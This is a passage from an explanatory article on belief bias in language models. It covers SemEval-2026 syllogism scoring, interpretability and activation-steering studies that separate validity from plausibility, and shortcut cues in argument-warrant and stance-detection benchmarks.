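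The size of the effect follows from the binomial distribution. Measured accuracy on one kind has a standard deviation of 100 × √(a(1 − a) / N) percentage points. The difference between two kinds has a standard deviation √2 times as large, and the average absolute value of a normally distributed difference is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. Multiplying these together gives

expected content effect ≈ 200 × √(a(1 − a) / (πN)).

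Subtask 1 had about 48 arguments of each kind. With so few, an unbiased model with 98% accuracy should have a content effect of about 2.3 by chance, which lowers its score to about 45. Kartáč and colleagues simulated such models and compared them with the real entries. Only four entries had a content effect significantly larger than an unbiased model would produce. The others may still have a belief bias too small for a test of this size to detect.

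A single error can also lower a score more than several errors do. The system in twelfth place on Subtask 1 made four errors in 191 arguments, an accuracy of 97.91%, and scored 95.81. The next system made one error and scored 57.68. The twelfth-place system's figures are consistent with one error on each of the four kinds of argument, which would leave the four accuracies almost equal. A larger test would only partly solve the problem, since Kartáč and colleagues calculate that one error in 1,000 arguments would still take more than 15 points off an otherwise perfect system's score.

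A much less accurate model can rank higher. Abi Akl and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Flan-T5, a small language model, on arguments in ordinary English, in several logical notations, or in both. A version given only logical formulas was 66.5% accurate and scored 26.5 in the ranking, while one given the English text and a different notation was 89.0% accurate but scored 24.1.

### The results

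The number of ranked systems in the table comes from Kartáč and colleagues, and the leaderboard results come from *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues, 2026).

| Subtask | Ranked systems | Perfect scores | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: English | 35 | at least 9 | 100 |
| 2: English, irrelevant premises | 14 | 2 | 100 |
| 3: Twelve languages | 13 | 3 | 100 |
| 4: Twelve languages, irrelevant premises | 15 | 0 | 97.2 |

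Scores fell steeply below the top places. On Subtask 2, the third-place system scored 99.47 and the fourth-place system 54.43, though the fourth-place system still judged 96.84% of the arguments correctly. Accuracy is a better guide than the score to how well these systems reason, and it was high for most of the entries whose results are known. Subtask 4 was clearly harder. The winner judged every argument correctly, but the next four systems had accuracies between 84.9% and 91.2%.

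### A perfect score by looking up the form

Muhamad and colleagues got their perfect score on Subtask 1 with a pipeline that leaves the logic to an ordinary program:

1. Gemini 3 Flash, a language model from Google, rewrites the argument as three standard sentences with letters for the categories. The argument about fish should become "Some A are B. All B are C. Some C are A."
2. A program identifies the pattern of each sentence and the position of the term that the premises share.
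3. The program looks up the resulting form in a table of the 24 valid ones. The form of the fish argument is in the table, so the answer is "valid".

*YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that extracts the syllogism's form and looks it up. This system also had a perfect score on Subtask 1.

In these systems, the table determines whether an argument is valid, and it contains no information about topics such as fish or penguins. The language model only translates English sentences into standard form. A perfect score therefore shows that the model can translate accurately, but not whether it would reject a plausible fallacy on its own.

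A correct answer does not guarantee that the translation was right. In the example that Muhamad and colleagues use to explain the first step, the premises are that some housecats enjoy chasing mice and that any animal that does is a feline. The conclusion is that all cats are animals. The standard version they print amounts to "All felines are animals. All cats are animals. All cats are felines." This is a different argument, and all of its sentences happen to be true. The change may just be a slip in the paper, but a translation distorted by prior belief would look like this. Both arguments are invalid, so the pipeline would give the correct answer anyway.

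Muhamad and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Flash to judge the arguments directly. Its accuracy was 98.43%, its content effect 2.13 and its score 45.74. That accuracy means three errors, so the pipeline gained 54 points by correcting three answers. (Muhamad and colleagues describe four errors, two in each direction, and say that they vary between runs.) The content effect is also close to what chance would produce at this accuracy.

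One of these errors may actually be a correct answer. Gemini accepted the argument that no bikes are cars, all bikes are vehicles, and therefore some vehicles are bikes. The answer key marks this invalid, and Muhamad and colleagues conclude that Gemini accepted it because it sounded plausible. But if bikes exist, as Aristotle's logic assumes, the conclusion follows from the second premise alone. Kartáč and colleagues consider an argument of the same form about birds to be logically valid, but not a proper syllogism, because "birds" appears in all three sentences. The lookup program rejects such arguments because it cannot find a term that the premises share and the conclusion lacks.

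### Errors in the answer key

Other items besides the argument about bikes are questionable. Kartáč and colleagues examined the 21 errors their system made on 500 training arguments and found that ten were due to wrong labels. In one example, the premises are that all animals are flightless and all birds are animals, and the conclusion is that no birds are not flightless. The conclusion follows from the premises, but the label was "invalid".

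Kartáč and colleagues found no such mistakes in the test set. Six of their system's ten errors came from differences between kinds of logic or from ambiguous wording, and the other four were clearly the system's fault. "It is not true that any flower is a plant" is a typical ambiguous premise. The organizers took it to mean that no flower is a plant, while the system took it to mean that at least one flower isn't. Given that all roses are flowers, "some roses are not plants" follows from the first reading but not from the second.

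A system must therefore share the organizers' conventions to get a perfect score. A careful logician who read some of these sentences differently would lose points, and at the top of the ranking even one such disagreement makes a large difference.

### Provers and smaller models

The benefit of a separate logic program is easier to see with a weaker language model. Kartáč and colleagues used Qwen3 4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, to translate each sentence into first-order logic. Prover9, an automated theorem prover, then checked whether the conclusion followed. The table shows the results on their 500 validation arguments.

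| Method | Accuracy | Content effect |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B judges the English argument | 84.17% | 14.67 |
| Qwen3 4B translates and then judges the formulas | 79.22% | 20.21 |
| Qwen3 4B translates and Prover9 judges the formulas | 95.83% | 2.28 |

An unbiased model with 84% accuracy would have a content effect of about 3.7 by chance on this many arguments, so chance cannot explain Qwen's 14.67. But without Qwen's accuracy on each kind of argument, we cannot tell how much of its effect is belief bias and how much is a preference for one answer.

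Formal notation did not help Qwen when it had to do the reasoning itself, possibly because the formulas still used English words as names, such as "computer(x)", which left the subject matter visible. A simple test would be to replace the words with letters. If the content effect stayed near 20 with letters alone, belief could not be its cause.

The syntax of the formulas also affected the size of the content effect. Qwen first wrote them in LaTeX, a mathematical typesetting notation common in training data, and a program converted them for Prover9. When Qwen had to write in Prover9's own syntax, 18% of its formulas contained syntax errors, and the content effect rose from 2.28 to 12.23. Errors in formulas can therefore look like a reasoning bias, as they did with Z3.

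### Training and prompting the model itself

Some competitors had the language model give the verdict and tried to remove the bias through training. Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, fine-tuned mDeBERTa, a small multilingual model, on arguments that a program generated from all 256 forms. The arguments used real nouns in plausible and implausible combinations, as well as meaningless symbols. Every version of the model scored perfectly on Subtask 1, including one given ordinary training with no penalty for bias.

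This is better evidence about the model than a perfect score from a lookup program, because the answer comes from the model alone. But the training data covered every possible form, so the test contained no new ones, and the model may have learned something equivalent to the table of 24 valid forms. It is still unknown whether the model would also ignore plausibility in a longer argument or in one that isn't a syllogism.

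The bias penalty, which Shaikh and colleagues modeled on the content effect, seemed to help in the multilingual test. Accuracy on Subtask 3 was 91.15% with ordinary training and 98.96% with the penalty. Adding examples from HANS, a dataset designed to expose shortcuts based on word overlap, brought accuracy to 100%. This addition corrected only two answers but raised the score from 57.74 to 100. On Subtask 2, the penalty lowered the score from 45.99 to 40.13, which reflects one more wrong verdict and a small drop in premise selection.

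Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, partly on arguments with abstract placeholders instead of real things. It reached 96.34% accuracy and a content effect of 2.15 on Subtask 1. By the formula from Kartáč and colleagues, an unbiased model with the same accuracy would average about 3.1, so only luck could have produced a better result for bias.

Prompting had less predictable effects. Akinfaderin and Diallo tried four prompts with each of three models on 200 arguments. Accuracy ranged from 79.5% to 89.0%, and the content effect ranged from 3.49 to 13.71. For Llama 4 Maverick, adding step-by-step reasoning to the examples in the prompt raised the content effect from 3.83 to 10.11, even though the examples included a plausible fallacy with an explanation of why it was invalid. Accuracy hardly changed. For Qwen3-32B, the same change to the prompt lowered the content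 effect from 11.37 to 5.20.

The scoring program may have contributed to these differences because it recorded "invalid" for any reply it could not interpret. A prompt that led to long or untidy replies could therefore bias the scores toward "invalid" and produce a content effect, even if plausibility did not influence the model. Counting unreadable replies separately would show whether this happened.

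### Translation and irrelevant premises

Translating an argument into another language can change its form. One English argument in the multilingual data has separate terms for dogs and canines, but its French version uses "chien" for both, so one premise becomes "every dog is a dog." The argument is still valid, since its conclusion now repeats the other premise, but Muhamad and colleagues' program rejected it because it found two terms instead of three. The program made six errors on Subtask 3 when it worked directly on the original languages, and five were of this kind. When Gemini first converted the logical structure into English, the system made none.

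Pipelines were less successful when the arguments included irrelevant premises. On Subtask 2, the pipeline of Muhamad and colleagues judged validity more accurately than Gemini alone (98.94% vs. 95.78%) but was worse at choosing the relevant premises (F1 of 95.43 vs. 98.94). On Subtask 4, even the version that converted the text to English judged only 90.63% of the arguments correctly. Gemini sometimes included an irrelevant sentence when it put an argument into standard form, so the program correctly judged an argument that differed from the original.

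This limits the remedy's use in ordinary reading comprehension. A passage from a contract or a news article has no marked premises, and most of its sentences fit none of the four patterns. The language model would have to identify the argument before a prover could check it, and plausibility could influence that step. Other researchers try to reduce the bias inside the model. For example, *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2026) uses vectors to separate the two concepts.

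## Where plausibility enters the model's judgement of validity

Researchers can't tell from a wrong verdict on a syllogism how plausibility affected it, but they can look for the effect in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. A language model represents each word or piece of a word as a list of several thousand numbers, which every layer updates. It predicts the next word, such as "valid" or "invalid", from the list at the end of the prompt. Comparing these lists across prompts can only reveal correlations, so researchers test for a cause by changing the numbers partway through the computation and checking whether the answer changes.

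### Directions for validity and plausibility

In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi tested ten models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Their 1,280 syllogisms cover all 64 possible pairs of premises, using ten sets of related terms such as labradors, dogs and canines. Half of the conclusions are true, such as "some dogs are canines", and half are false, such as "some dogs are cats".

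The table shows the percentage accuracy of two of the models when they answered directly and when they reasoned step by step first. The content effect here equals the acceptance gap from the SemEval discussion, so a simple preference for "valid" or "invalid" does not raise it.

| Model and prompt | Valid, plausible | Valid, implausible | Invalid, plausible | Invalid, implausible | Content effect |
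|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, direct | 100 | 60.9 | 67.5 | 98.0 | 34.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, step by step | 98.7 | 93.1 | 86.7 | 100 | 9.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, direct | 97.3 | 60.9 | 90.8 | 97.1 | 21.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, step by step | 98.7 | 97.7 | 97.5 | 100 | 1.7 |

All ten models showed belief bias when they answered directly, with content effects from 6.3 to 41.8 points. To find out how the models represent validity and plausibility, the researchers computed a vector for each concept at every layer:

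1. They gave the model the syllogisms and recorded its activations just before it output its verdict.
2. They averaged the activations for the arguments that the model called valid, and separately for those it called invalid. They sorted by the model's verdict, whether or not it was correct.
3. They subtracted the "invalid" average from the "valid" average. The result is the validity vector.
4. They repeated the procedure with 1,056 single statements that the model had to judge true or false. This gave the plausibility vector.

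The researchers then tested whether the validity and plausibility vectors could control the model's answers. They added the validity vector to the model's activations if it had labelled an argument invalid, and subtracted it if the model had labelled the argument valid. In early layers this changed almost no verdicts, but in some late layers it reversed nearly all of them. The plausibility vector had the same effect on true-or-false judgements.

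To compare the two vectors, Bertolazzi and colleagues used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles:

cosine similarity = (v · p) / (|v| |p|)

Here v is the validity vector and p is the plausibility vector. For the two models in the table, the average similarity between these vectors was 0.48 to 0.64 in the layers where steering reversed more than three quarters of the answers. This corresponds to angles of about 50 to 61 degrees, so the vectors overlap considerably but are not identical. As controls, the researchers computed vectors for whether a request is harmless and whether one term is broader than another. The control vectors' similarities to the validity vector were much closer to zero, between −0.17 and 0.13.

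### Changing a verdict with the plausibility vector

A simplified example shows how the overlap could change the model's verdict. Suppose activations have only two coordinates, and the model labels an argument "valid" whenever the first is positive. Let the validity vector be (1, 0) and the plausibility vector (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine similarity is 0.6. The model labels an argument at (−0.4, 0) "invalid". Adding the plausibility vector moves the activation to (0.2, 0.8), which changes the label to "valid" although the argument's logic is the same. If the plausibility vector were (0, 1), it would not overlap with the validity vector, and adding it would not change the label.

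Bertolazzi and colleagues found this effect in real models. In some late layers, the plausibility vector reversed most validity judgements, and the validity vector reversed most true-or-false judgements. Nine of the ten models had at least one layer where more than three quarters of the answers changed. In the remaining model, Qwen3-4B, about half did.

This is causal evidence that the vectors can partly substitute for each other, but it does not establish what they represent. The researchers took the activations just before the answer and sorted them by that answer. "Valid" and "true" both express approval, and "invalid" and "false" disapproval, so the vectors may overlap because both contain a general signal to approve. That signal could arise after the model has finished judging the argument. The controls do not rule this out, because calling a request harmless or a term broader does not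 express approval of a claim. A better control would be another judgement of approval that has little to do with truth, such as whether a sentence is grammatical.

Step-by-step reasoning greatly reduced the content effect, but the similarity between the vectors did not differ significantly between the two kinds of prompt. This also suggests that the overlap is not enough to produce belief bias. The written reasoning may have already determined the model's verdict, and the vectors may only have captured the answer it was about to give.

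### The correlation across models

The researchers also checked whether models with more similar vectors had larger content effects. They fitted a regression to 57 combinations of model and prompt, with the content effect on a scale from −1 to 1:

content effect = −0.260 + 0.557 × similarity + 0.188 (if the model answers directly)

An increase of 0.1 in similarity is associated with a content effect about 5.6 points larger, and answering directly with a content effect 18.8 points larger. The similarity coefficient is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 1.01, and the 57 combinations come from only ten models.

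Part of the correlation may come from how the researchers built the validity vector. Based on the published accuracies, 67% of the test arguments that Qwen2.5-32B directly called valid had plausible conclusions, versus 38% of those it called invalid. Subtracting the average for one group from the average for the other therefore captures some of the difference between plausible and implausible conclusions. A more biased model will have a larger imbalance, which could make its vectors more similar even if the similarity did not cause the bias. Giving plausible and implausible arguments equal weight in each average would remove this problem.

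Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that models learn to conflate validity with plausibility because most valid arguments in their training texts also have true premises, and therefore true conclusions. They did not test this explanation.

### A circuit for completing syllogisms

Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, looked for the parts of a model that handle syllogisms. They mainly studied GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 model with 345 million parameters. The model had to complete arguments such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". They counted an answer as correct if the model gave "C" a higher probability than "B".

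The researchers focused on GPT-2 Medium's 384 attention heads, components that move information from one position in a text to another. To find the relevant ones, they replaced the second "B" with a different letter, which broke the link between the premises. They then ran the model on the broken argument, restoring the original activations of one component at a time. If this brought back the preference for "C", the component carried information needed for the correct answer.

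They describe a process with four phases:

1. Some heads favor "B", because the prompt begins with "All A are B" and the conclusion repeats "all A are".
2. Heads in layers 5 to 7 detect that "B" occurs in both premises.
3. A head in layer 11 uses this information to lower the score for "B".
4. Later heads carry information about "C" to the end of the prompt, and "C" overtakes "B".

To test this circuit, the researchers switched off heads by replacing their activations with averages. Performance fell when they switched off the circuit's heads and recovered when they kept only those heads on. The same happened when they replaced the letters with words that made the premises true, such as "All men are humans. All humans are mortal."

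When the premises were false, as in "All pilots are people. All people are blond," the circuit was still necessary but could no longer restore the model's original performance alone. Kim and colleagues infer that additional heads bring world knowledge into the process. They did not identify these heads individually, so the heads' role is less certain than that of the head in layer 11.

Another intervention gives more direct evidence that the subject matter affects the answer. It changed the argument's subject term, which should not affect the choice between the other two terms. When the terms were letters, the model's preference for the correct term changed by close to zero on average. When they were words, the preference fell by about three times its original size, although the effect varied widely between arguments. The experiment does not show which heads were responsible for this effect.

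The task also differs from judging validity. "All pilots are people" repeats one of the premises, so it follows from them too, and a model that prefers "people" to "blond" has not made a logical error. Every argument in the test has a valid completion, so the circuit can't explain why a model accepts a plausible fallacy.

The effect of false premises varied by model. Llama 3.2 1B correctly completed 81% of the arguments with true premises and 70% of those with false ones, while Pythia-1B correctly completed 31% and 43%, respectively. Both models had activation patterns compatible with the circuit in GPT-2. Qwen2.5 models also suppressed the repeated term, but did so at the end of the prompt.

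Neither study identifies exactly where plausibility enters the judgement. Bertolazzi and colleagues' vectors work best in late layers, where the answer may already be nearly complete. Changing a word, as Kim and colleagues did, can affect everything the model computes after reading it.

### Activation steering as a remedy

Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, tried to correct judgements of validity in eight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, without retraining them. Simple classifiers distinguished valid from invalid arguments most accurately when they used activations from about three quarters of the way through the layers. This is only a correlation, because a model may not use all the information its activations contain, but it guided the choice of where to intervene.

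The researchers averaged the activations from a model's correct verdicts on 2,400 training syllogisms and subtracted the average from its wrong verdicts. They added the resulting vector at the last word of the prompt, in the third quarter of the layers:

new activation = old activation + α × steering vector

The number α sets the strength and direction of the change. In the simplest version, α is the same for every argument. This fixed version did not help Llama 3.2 3B or Qwen2.5 3B, so the researchers tried two conditional versions, CAST and K-CAST. In earlier work, CAST applied a vector only when an input met some condition. The adapted versions apply the vector for every argument, and the condition determines only whether to add or subtract it.

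Both versions use the activations to predict whether the argument is valid, then steer the model toward that answer. CAST bases its prediction on vectors that summarize the valid and the invalid training arguments. K-CAST finds the training arguments with the most similar activations and takes a majority vote of their correct labels.

The table shows results on 2,400 test arguments without examples in the prompt. All accuracies and content effects are in percentage terms.

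| Model | Steering | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Content effect before | Content effect after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Fixed, α = −0.9 | 58.2 | 73.6 | 44.0 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed, α = 0.9 | 78.3 | 85.1 | 30.8 | 14.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Fixed, α = 0.6 | 85.0 | 83.3 | 8.5 | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fixed, α = −1.5 | 88.9 | 89.9 | 5.4 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | CAST | 77.8 | 81.0 | 17.5 | 15.7 |
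| Llama 3.2 3B | K-CAST | 77.8 | 92.6 | 17.5 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | CAST | 85.3 | 85.9 | 7.1 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | K-CAST | 85.3 | 85.3 | 7.1 | 5.2 |

Steering clearly changed the models' answers, but the lower content effects do not prove that it reduced belief bias. This content effect also rises when a model prefers one label, as the SemEval metric does. Valentino and colleagues found that a negative α generally raised accuracy on valid arguments, while a positive α raised it on invalid ones. The vector may therefore mainly shift the model's answers towards "valid" or "invalid". This could even out the model's accuracy across the two kinds of argument and lower the content effect without making it less sensitive to plausibility.

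The best results for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 7B support this interpretation. Both came from a negative α, which moves the activations away from those associated with correct verdicts. However, the researchers seem to have chosen the best α on the test arguments, which would make the gains look somewhat larger than they would be on new ones.

The settings were ranked by accuracy divided by content effect, which can hide a loss of accuracy. When the prompt included worked examples, the top-ranked setting for Llama 3.1 8B lowered its accuracy from 40.6% to 30.7%. The ratio still improved slightly because the content effect fell from 20.3 to 14.8.

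K-CAST's gain of 15 points on Llama 3.2 3B is harder to attribute to a shift toward one label, because the steering direction depends on the argument. However, K-CAST chooses that direction by a vote among the correct labels of similar training arguments. The training and test arguments share the same logical forms, so the vote may work partly by recognizing the form. The result does suggest that Llama's activations contained information about validity that the model was not using. Comparing K-CAST's accuracy with that of the vote alone would show whether steering added anything.

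### Separating the argument from its subject matter

Bertolazzi and colleagues tried a different remedy. They averaged a model's activations over the whole validity task and subtracted its average over the true-or-false task. Adding 1.5 times this difference at a suitable layer reduced Qwen2.5-32B's content effect from 34.8 to 7.2 points, but accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. The model still made many mistakes, but they depended less on plausibility.

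For Qwen3-14B, the content effect fell from 21.3 to 4.3 points and accuracy rose from 86.5% to 96.7%. The 96.7% figure may be a copying error, because one of the paper's tables gives the same accuracy for this model with step-by-step reasoning.

The researchers take this remedy's success as evidence that mixing validity with plausibility causes the bias. Its success supports a weaker conclusion, because the two tasks also differ in their instructions and in the form of the text. The vector may push the model toward treating the prompt as an argument instead of a statement to check against the facts. That effect would be useful, but it could occur without separating the validity and plausibility vectors.

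In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations on syllogisms about letters as a target. For an argument about flowers, for example, a small network called an Abstractor predicts the activations that would result if letters replaced the nouns. The method then blends this prediction into the model's activations across several middle layers.

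Each model's score was its accuracy multiplied by 1 minus the belief gap, which is the difference in accuracy between arguments where logic and plausibility agree and those where they conflict. On English syllogisms, steering raised the average score of six models from 58.1 to 97.0. A score of 97 requires an accuracy of at least 97% and a belief gap of at most about 3 points, so this is stronger evidence of reduced belief bias than the results for a fixed vector. Abstractors trained only on English also raised the average score in other languages, from 47.8 to 85.6 in six widely used ones and from 52.0 to 68.4 in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu.

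The steered models also did 4 to 17% better, depending on the model, than they had on the English syllogisms with letters. Removing the influence of subject matter should at best bring them to that level. The additional gain probably comes from how Maraia and colleagues trained the Abstractors. They rewarded predictions that resembled correctly judged arguments of the same validity and penalized those that resembled arguments of the opposite validity. The networks could therefore learn to recognize validity as well as to ignore the nouns.

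Step-by-step prompting scored only 72.0 on average in their English tests, which seems to conflict with its success in Bertolazzi and colleagues' study. The choice of models may explain the difference. Qwen2.5-7B appears in both studies with similar step-by-step results, 81.7 in one and about 76.5 in the other when calculated with the same formula.

Another practical limitation of steering is that it needs access to a model's internals, so outside users cannot apply it to models whose developers keep the weights private. Akinfaderin and Diallo point out that their combination of voting and a logic solver does not need this access.

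### From syllogisms to passages

None of these four studies tested its vectors or circuit on questions about ordinary passages. Such questions don't have marked premises and two fixed answers, as syllogism tests do, so a vector computed from syllogisms may not work on them.

Valentino and colleagues tested steering on other reasoning tasks, with mixed results. ProntoQA requires deductions from several premises, and Rulebreakers tests whether a model can detect cases where formal logic differs from an inference that people would accept as factual. The table gives accuracy before and after steering with vectors from the syllogisms.

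| Model | ProntoQA before | ProntoQA after | Rulebreakers before | Rulebreakers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49.6 | 53.6 | 40.2 | 38.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62.2 | 52.2 | 92.0 | 85.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.6 | 56.4 | 88.2 | 88.2 |

Gemma's losses show that a model can get worse at related tasks even when its content effect on syllogisms falls. Maraia and colleagues found a similar drop in accuracy on multilingual exam questions, where their steering did more harm on factual subjects, such as geography and biology, than on reasoning subjects, such as formal logic. Accuracy on passage questions would probably fall too, because a reader needs to know what the words mean to connect "physician" in a question with "doctor" in the text.

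A vector for truth may also change when a model reads a passage. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) used four models' activations to estimate how likely statements were to be true in different contexts. Even irrelevant context changed these estimates considerably. An intervention also showed that a premise's position along a truth vector partly determines the position of a related conclusion. A plausibility vector computed from isolated statements may therefore not represent the same thing after several paragraphs of text.

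Steering has also worked on a related problem, conflicts between a passage and a model's stored knowledge. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) applied steering settings from simple passages with swapped names to the longer false passages of FaithEval, and the models became more faithful to those passages. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) also presents a steering direction meant to generalize across knowledge conflicts. But these methods affect whether a model uses the passage or its stored knowledge, and a model can rely entirely on the passage and still draw a plausible conclusion that does not follow from it.

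*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) tests something closer to everyday inference from a text. The study gave 142 people and 46 language models short scenarios with two possible completions. In one, the soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. The correct answer is that the soup gets colder, but people and models often chose "warmer". Both did much better when the soup was on the stove.

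The researchers then identified neurons that responded more to the content of a scenario and others that responded more to its structure. When they disturbed the neurons' activity, they found that the content-sensitive ones were mainly responsible for the similarity between the models' answers and people's. This is causal evidence that content matters outside syllogisms. However, knowing what a stove does is part of the task here, so sensitivity to content is not necessarily a bias.

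A direct test could use passages that state a rule and a fact, with believable and unbelievable conclusions that do or do not follow. Researchers could apply vectors computed from syllogisms and check whether the acceptance gap shrinks. They would also need to ask ordinary comprehension questions about the same passages to check that the model still understands them.

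## Argument and stance tasks that can be solved without reading the argument

On disputed topics such as abortion or monopolies, researchers can't decide in advance which answers are believable. They can still test whether a model uses the argument at all by hiding part of it, or changing it so that the correct answer reverses, and then measuring the model's accuracy. They have tested models this way on finding the unstated assumption behind an argument and on deciding which side a text is on. In both tasks, models got many answers right without the information a reader would need.

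### Finding the unstated assumption

Someone who says "It's raining, so you should take an umbrella" assumes that getting wet is bad. Argumentation theorists call such an assumption a warrant. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2017) turned warrants into a multiple-choice test. Each item has a claim, a reason and two candidate warrants, one connecting the reason to the claim and the other connecting it to the opposite claim. The table shows an item from the test set.

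| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Claim | Google is not a harmful monopoly. |
| Reason | People can choose not to use Google. |
| Correct warrant | Other search engines do not redirect to Google. |
| Wrong warrant | All other search engines redirect to Google. |

If every other search engine sent its users to Google, people would have no real choice, and the reason would no longer support the claim.

The arguments come from readers' comments on debates in the *New York Times*. Paid online workers wrote the warrants, starting with the wrong one. For example, one commenter argued that declawing cats should be illegal because cats need their claws for defense and instinct. A worker wrote an assumption under which the same reason would support the opposite claim, "most house cats don't face enemies". A worker then changed it as little as possible to make it support the original claim, producing "most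 house cats face enemies".

After several rounds of checks, 1,970 items remained. Habernal and colleagues used the 1,210 items from debates in 2011–2015 for training, 316 from 2016 for validation and 444 from 2017 for testing. On a sample of 100 test items, 173 people averaged 79.8%, and those with extensive training in reasoning or argumentation averaged 90.9%. People who knew the topic did no better than those who didn't. The researchers' best model got 56.0%, compared with 50% for guessing.

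Because the two warrants are similar, a model can't succeed by choosing the one that is closer to the topic. But the easiest way to reverse a sentence's meaning with a small change is to add or remove a "not". If workers added "not" more often than they removed it, a model could use the word to predict the answer.

### Coverage and productivity of a cue

BERT, a pretrained model from 2018, seemed to come close to human performance on the task. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) fine-tuned it 20 times from different random starting points. The best run got 77.0% of the test items right, three points below the human average. The median was 71.2%, and five runs learned almost nothing. Niven and Kao found the best score suspicious because nothing in the task explained how search engines or monopolies work.

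They looked for cues, words that occur more often in correct warrants than in wrong ones, and measured each cue in two ways:

- Coverage = items where exactly one of the two warrants contains the cue / all items
- Productivity = items where that warrant is the correct one / items where exactly one warrant contains the cue

Suppose a dataset has ten items. In eight of them only one warrant contains "not", and in six of those eight it is the correct warrant. Coverage is 8/10 = 80%, and productivity is 6/8 = 75%. A program that always picks the warrant with "not" and guesses on the other two items would get 6 + 1 = 7 of the ten right on average. In general, its expected accuracy is

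coverage × productivity + (1 − coverage) × 50%.

"Not" was the strongest single-word cue in the real data. The last column of the table applies this formula to Niven and Kao's figures.

| Part of the dataset | Coverage of "not" | Productivity of "not" | Accuracy from "not" alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 66% | 65% | 60% |
| Validation | 44% | 62% | 55% |
| Test | 77% | 52% | 52% |
| All | 64% | 61% | 57% |

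Looking for "not" clearly helps a model on the training data, but on the test set the word predicts the answer barely better than chance, so it can't explain BERT's score by itself. Niven and Kao also found weaker cues, including "is", "do" and "are", and pairs of words such as "will not" and "cannot". BERT seemed to depend on "not" less than two simpler models did, which suggests that it had learned to combine several cues.

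Niven and Kao trained and tested BERT with parts of the argument missing to see how well it could perform using such cues. The table gives its accuracy on the test set.

| What BERT received | Best run | Median run |
|---|---|---|
| Claim, reason and warrants | 77.0% | 71.2% |
| Warrants only | 71.2% | 67.5% |
| Reason and warrants | 75.0% | 57.4% |
| Claim and warrants | 73.2% | 50.3% |

BERT's best run was right 71.2% of the time when given only the warrants, which leave no argument to complete. Niven and Kao add the four points gained from including the reason and the two gained from including the claim, arrive at 77%, and conclude that cues account for BERT's entire performance. This sum is less conclusive than it looks because it combines the best runs of different models, and the median run did worse with the reason than without it.

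A reader who sees the reason but not the claim also has a fair chance of solving an item by reasoning, because Habernal and colleagues kept only reasons that their crowd workers thought pointed to the original claim. For example, someone who reads that cats need their claws can guess that the commenter opposes declawing and choose the warrant that fits.

Even the score for warrants alone may not come entirely from cue words. In the Google item, the correct warrant is also true, so a model could choose it from general knowledge, which would be belief bias. The same strategy would probably fail on the cat item, where the correct warrant is more doubtful than the alternative. Hiding the argument shows that a model doesn't need it, but doesn't show whether the model relies on cue words or on beliefs about the world.

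### Negating the claim

In this task, the wrong warrant supports the opposite claim. Niven and Kao could therefore remove the advantage of both strategies by making a mirror image of every item, with the claim negated and the warrants' labels swapped.

In the mirrored version of the Google item, the claim is that Google is a harmful monopoly, and the reason stays the same. The correct warrant is now that every other search engine redirects to Google, which was the wrong warrant in the original item.

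The adversarial dataset contains both versions. A model that ignores the claim picks the same warrant in each version, so it is right once and wrong once, for an accuracy of exactly 50%. This holds whether it chooses by the word "not" or by which warrant is true. The productivity of every cue in the warrants also becomes 50%.

Niven and Kao trained BERT on the original items and tested it on the adversarial set, where its accuracy was 50.4% on average and 53.3% in the best run. They conclude that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". That is a fair description of a model trained on the original 1,210 items, but the result is weaker evidence about what BERT could learn from better data. Training on mirrored items raised accuracy above chance, though Niven and Kao attribute this to word patterns that link claims to warrants.

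Habernal and colleagues had earlier added mirrored items to their training data and found that their models did no better than chance on the ordinary test set. They suspected that the opposing claims were too similar in wording for the models to tell apart. In hindsight, the mirrored items had probably also removed the cues from the training data.

The human average of 79.8% applies only to the original items. The mirrored items need the warrant that workers invented for the opposite claim to be convincing, but Habernal and colleagues had discarded only the 30% that seemed least logical. Niven and Kao give no human score for the adversarial set, so the best realistic score is unknown, though presumably well above 53%.

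These results are now mainly of historical interest as a measure of what language models can do, but the method is still useful. If a newer model scored 90% on the original items, nobody could tell without the mirrored ones how much of that score came from reading the arguments.

### Hiding the text or the target

Stance detection means deciding whether a text is for or against a named target, such as a politician or a policy. Many datasets also have a neutral label. The same text can be for one target and against another, so the model has to consider both the text and the target. Ng, Cruickshank and Lee (2025), in *Examining the Influence of Political Bias on Large Language Model Performance*, describe a tweet that asks God for more patience, with atheism as the target. The tweet is friendly in tone, but a prayer does not support atheism. Three of the five models whose answers they print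 labeled it "for".

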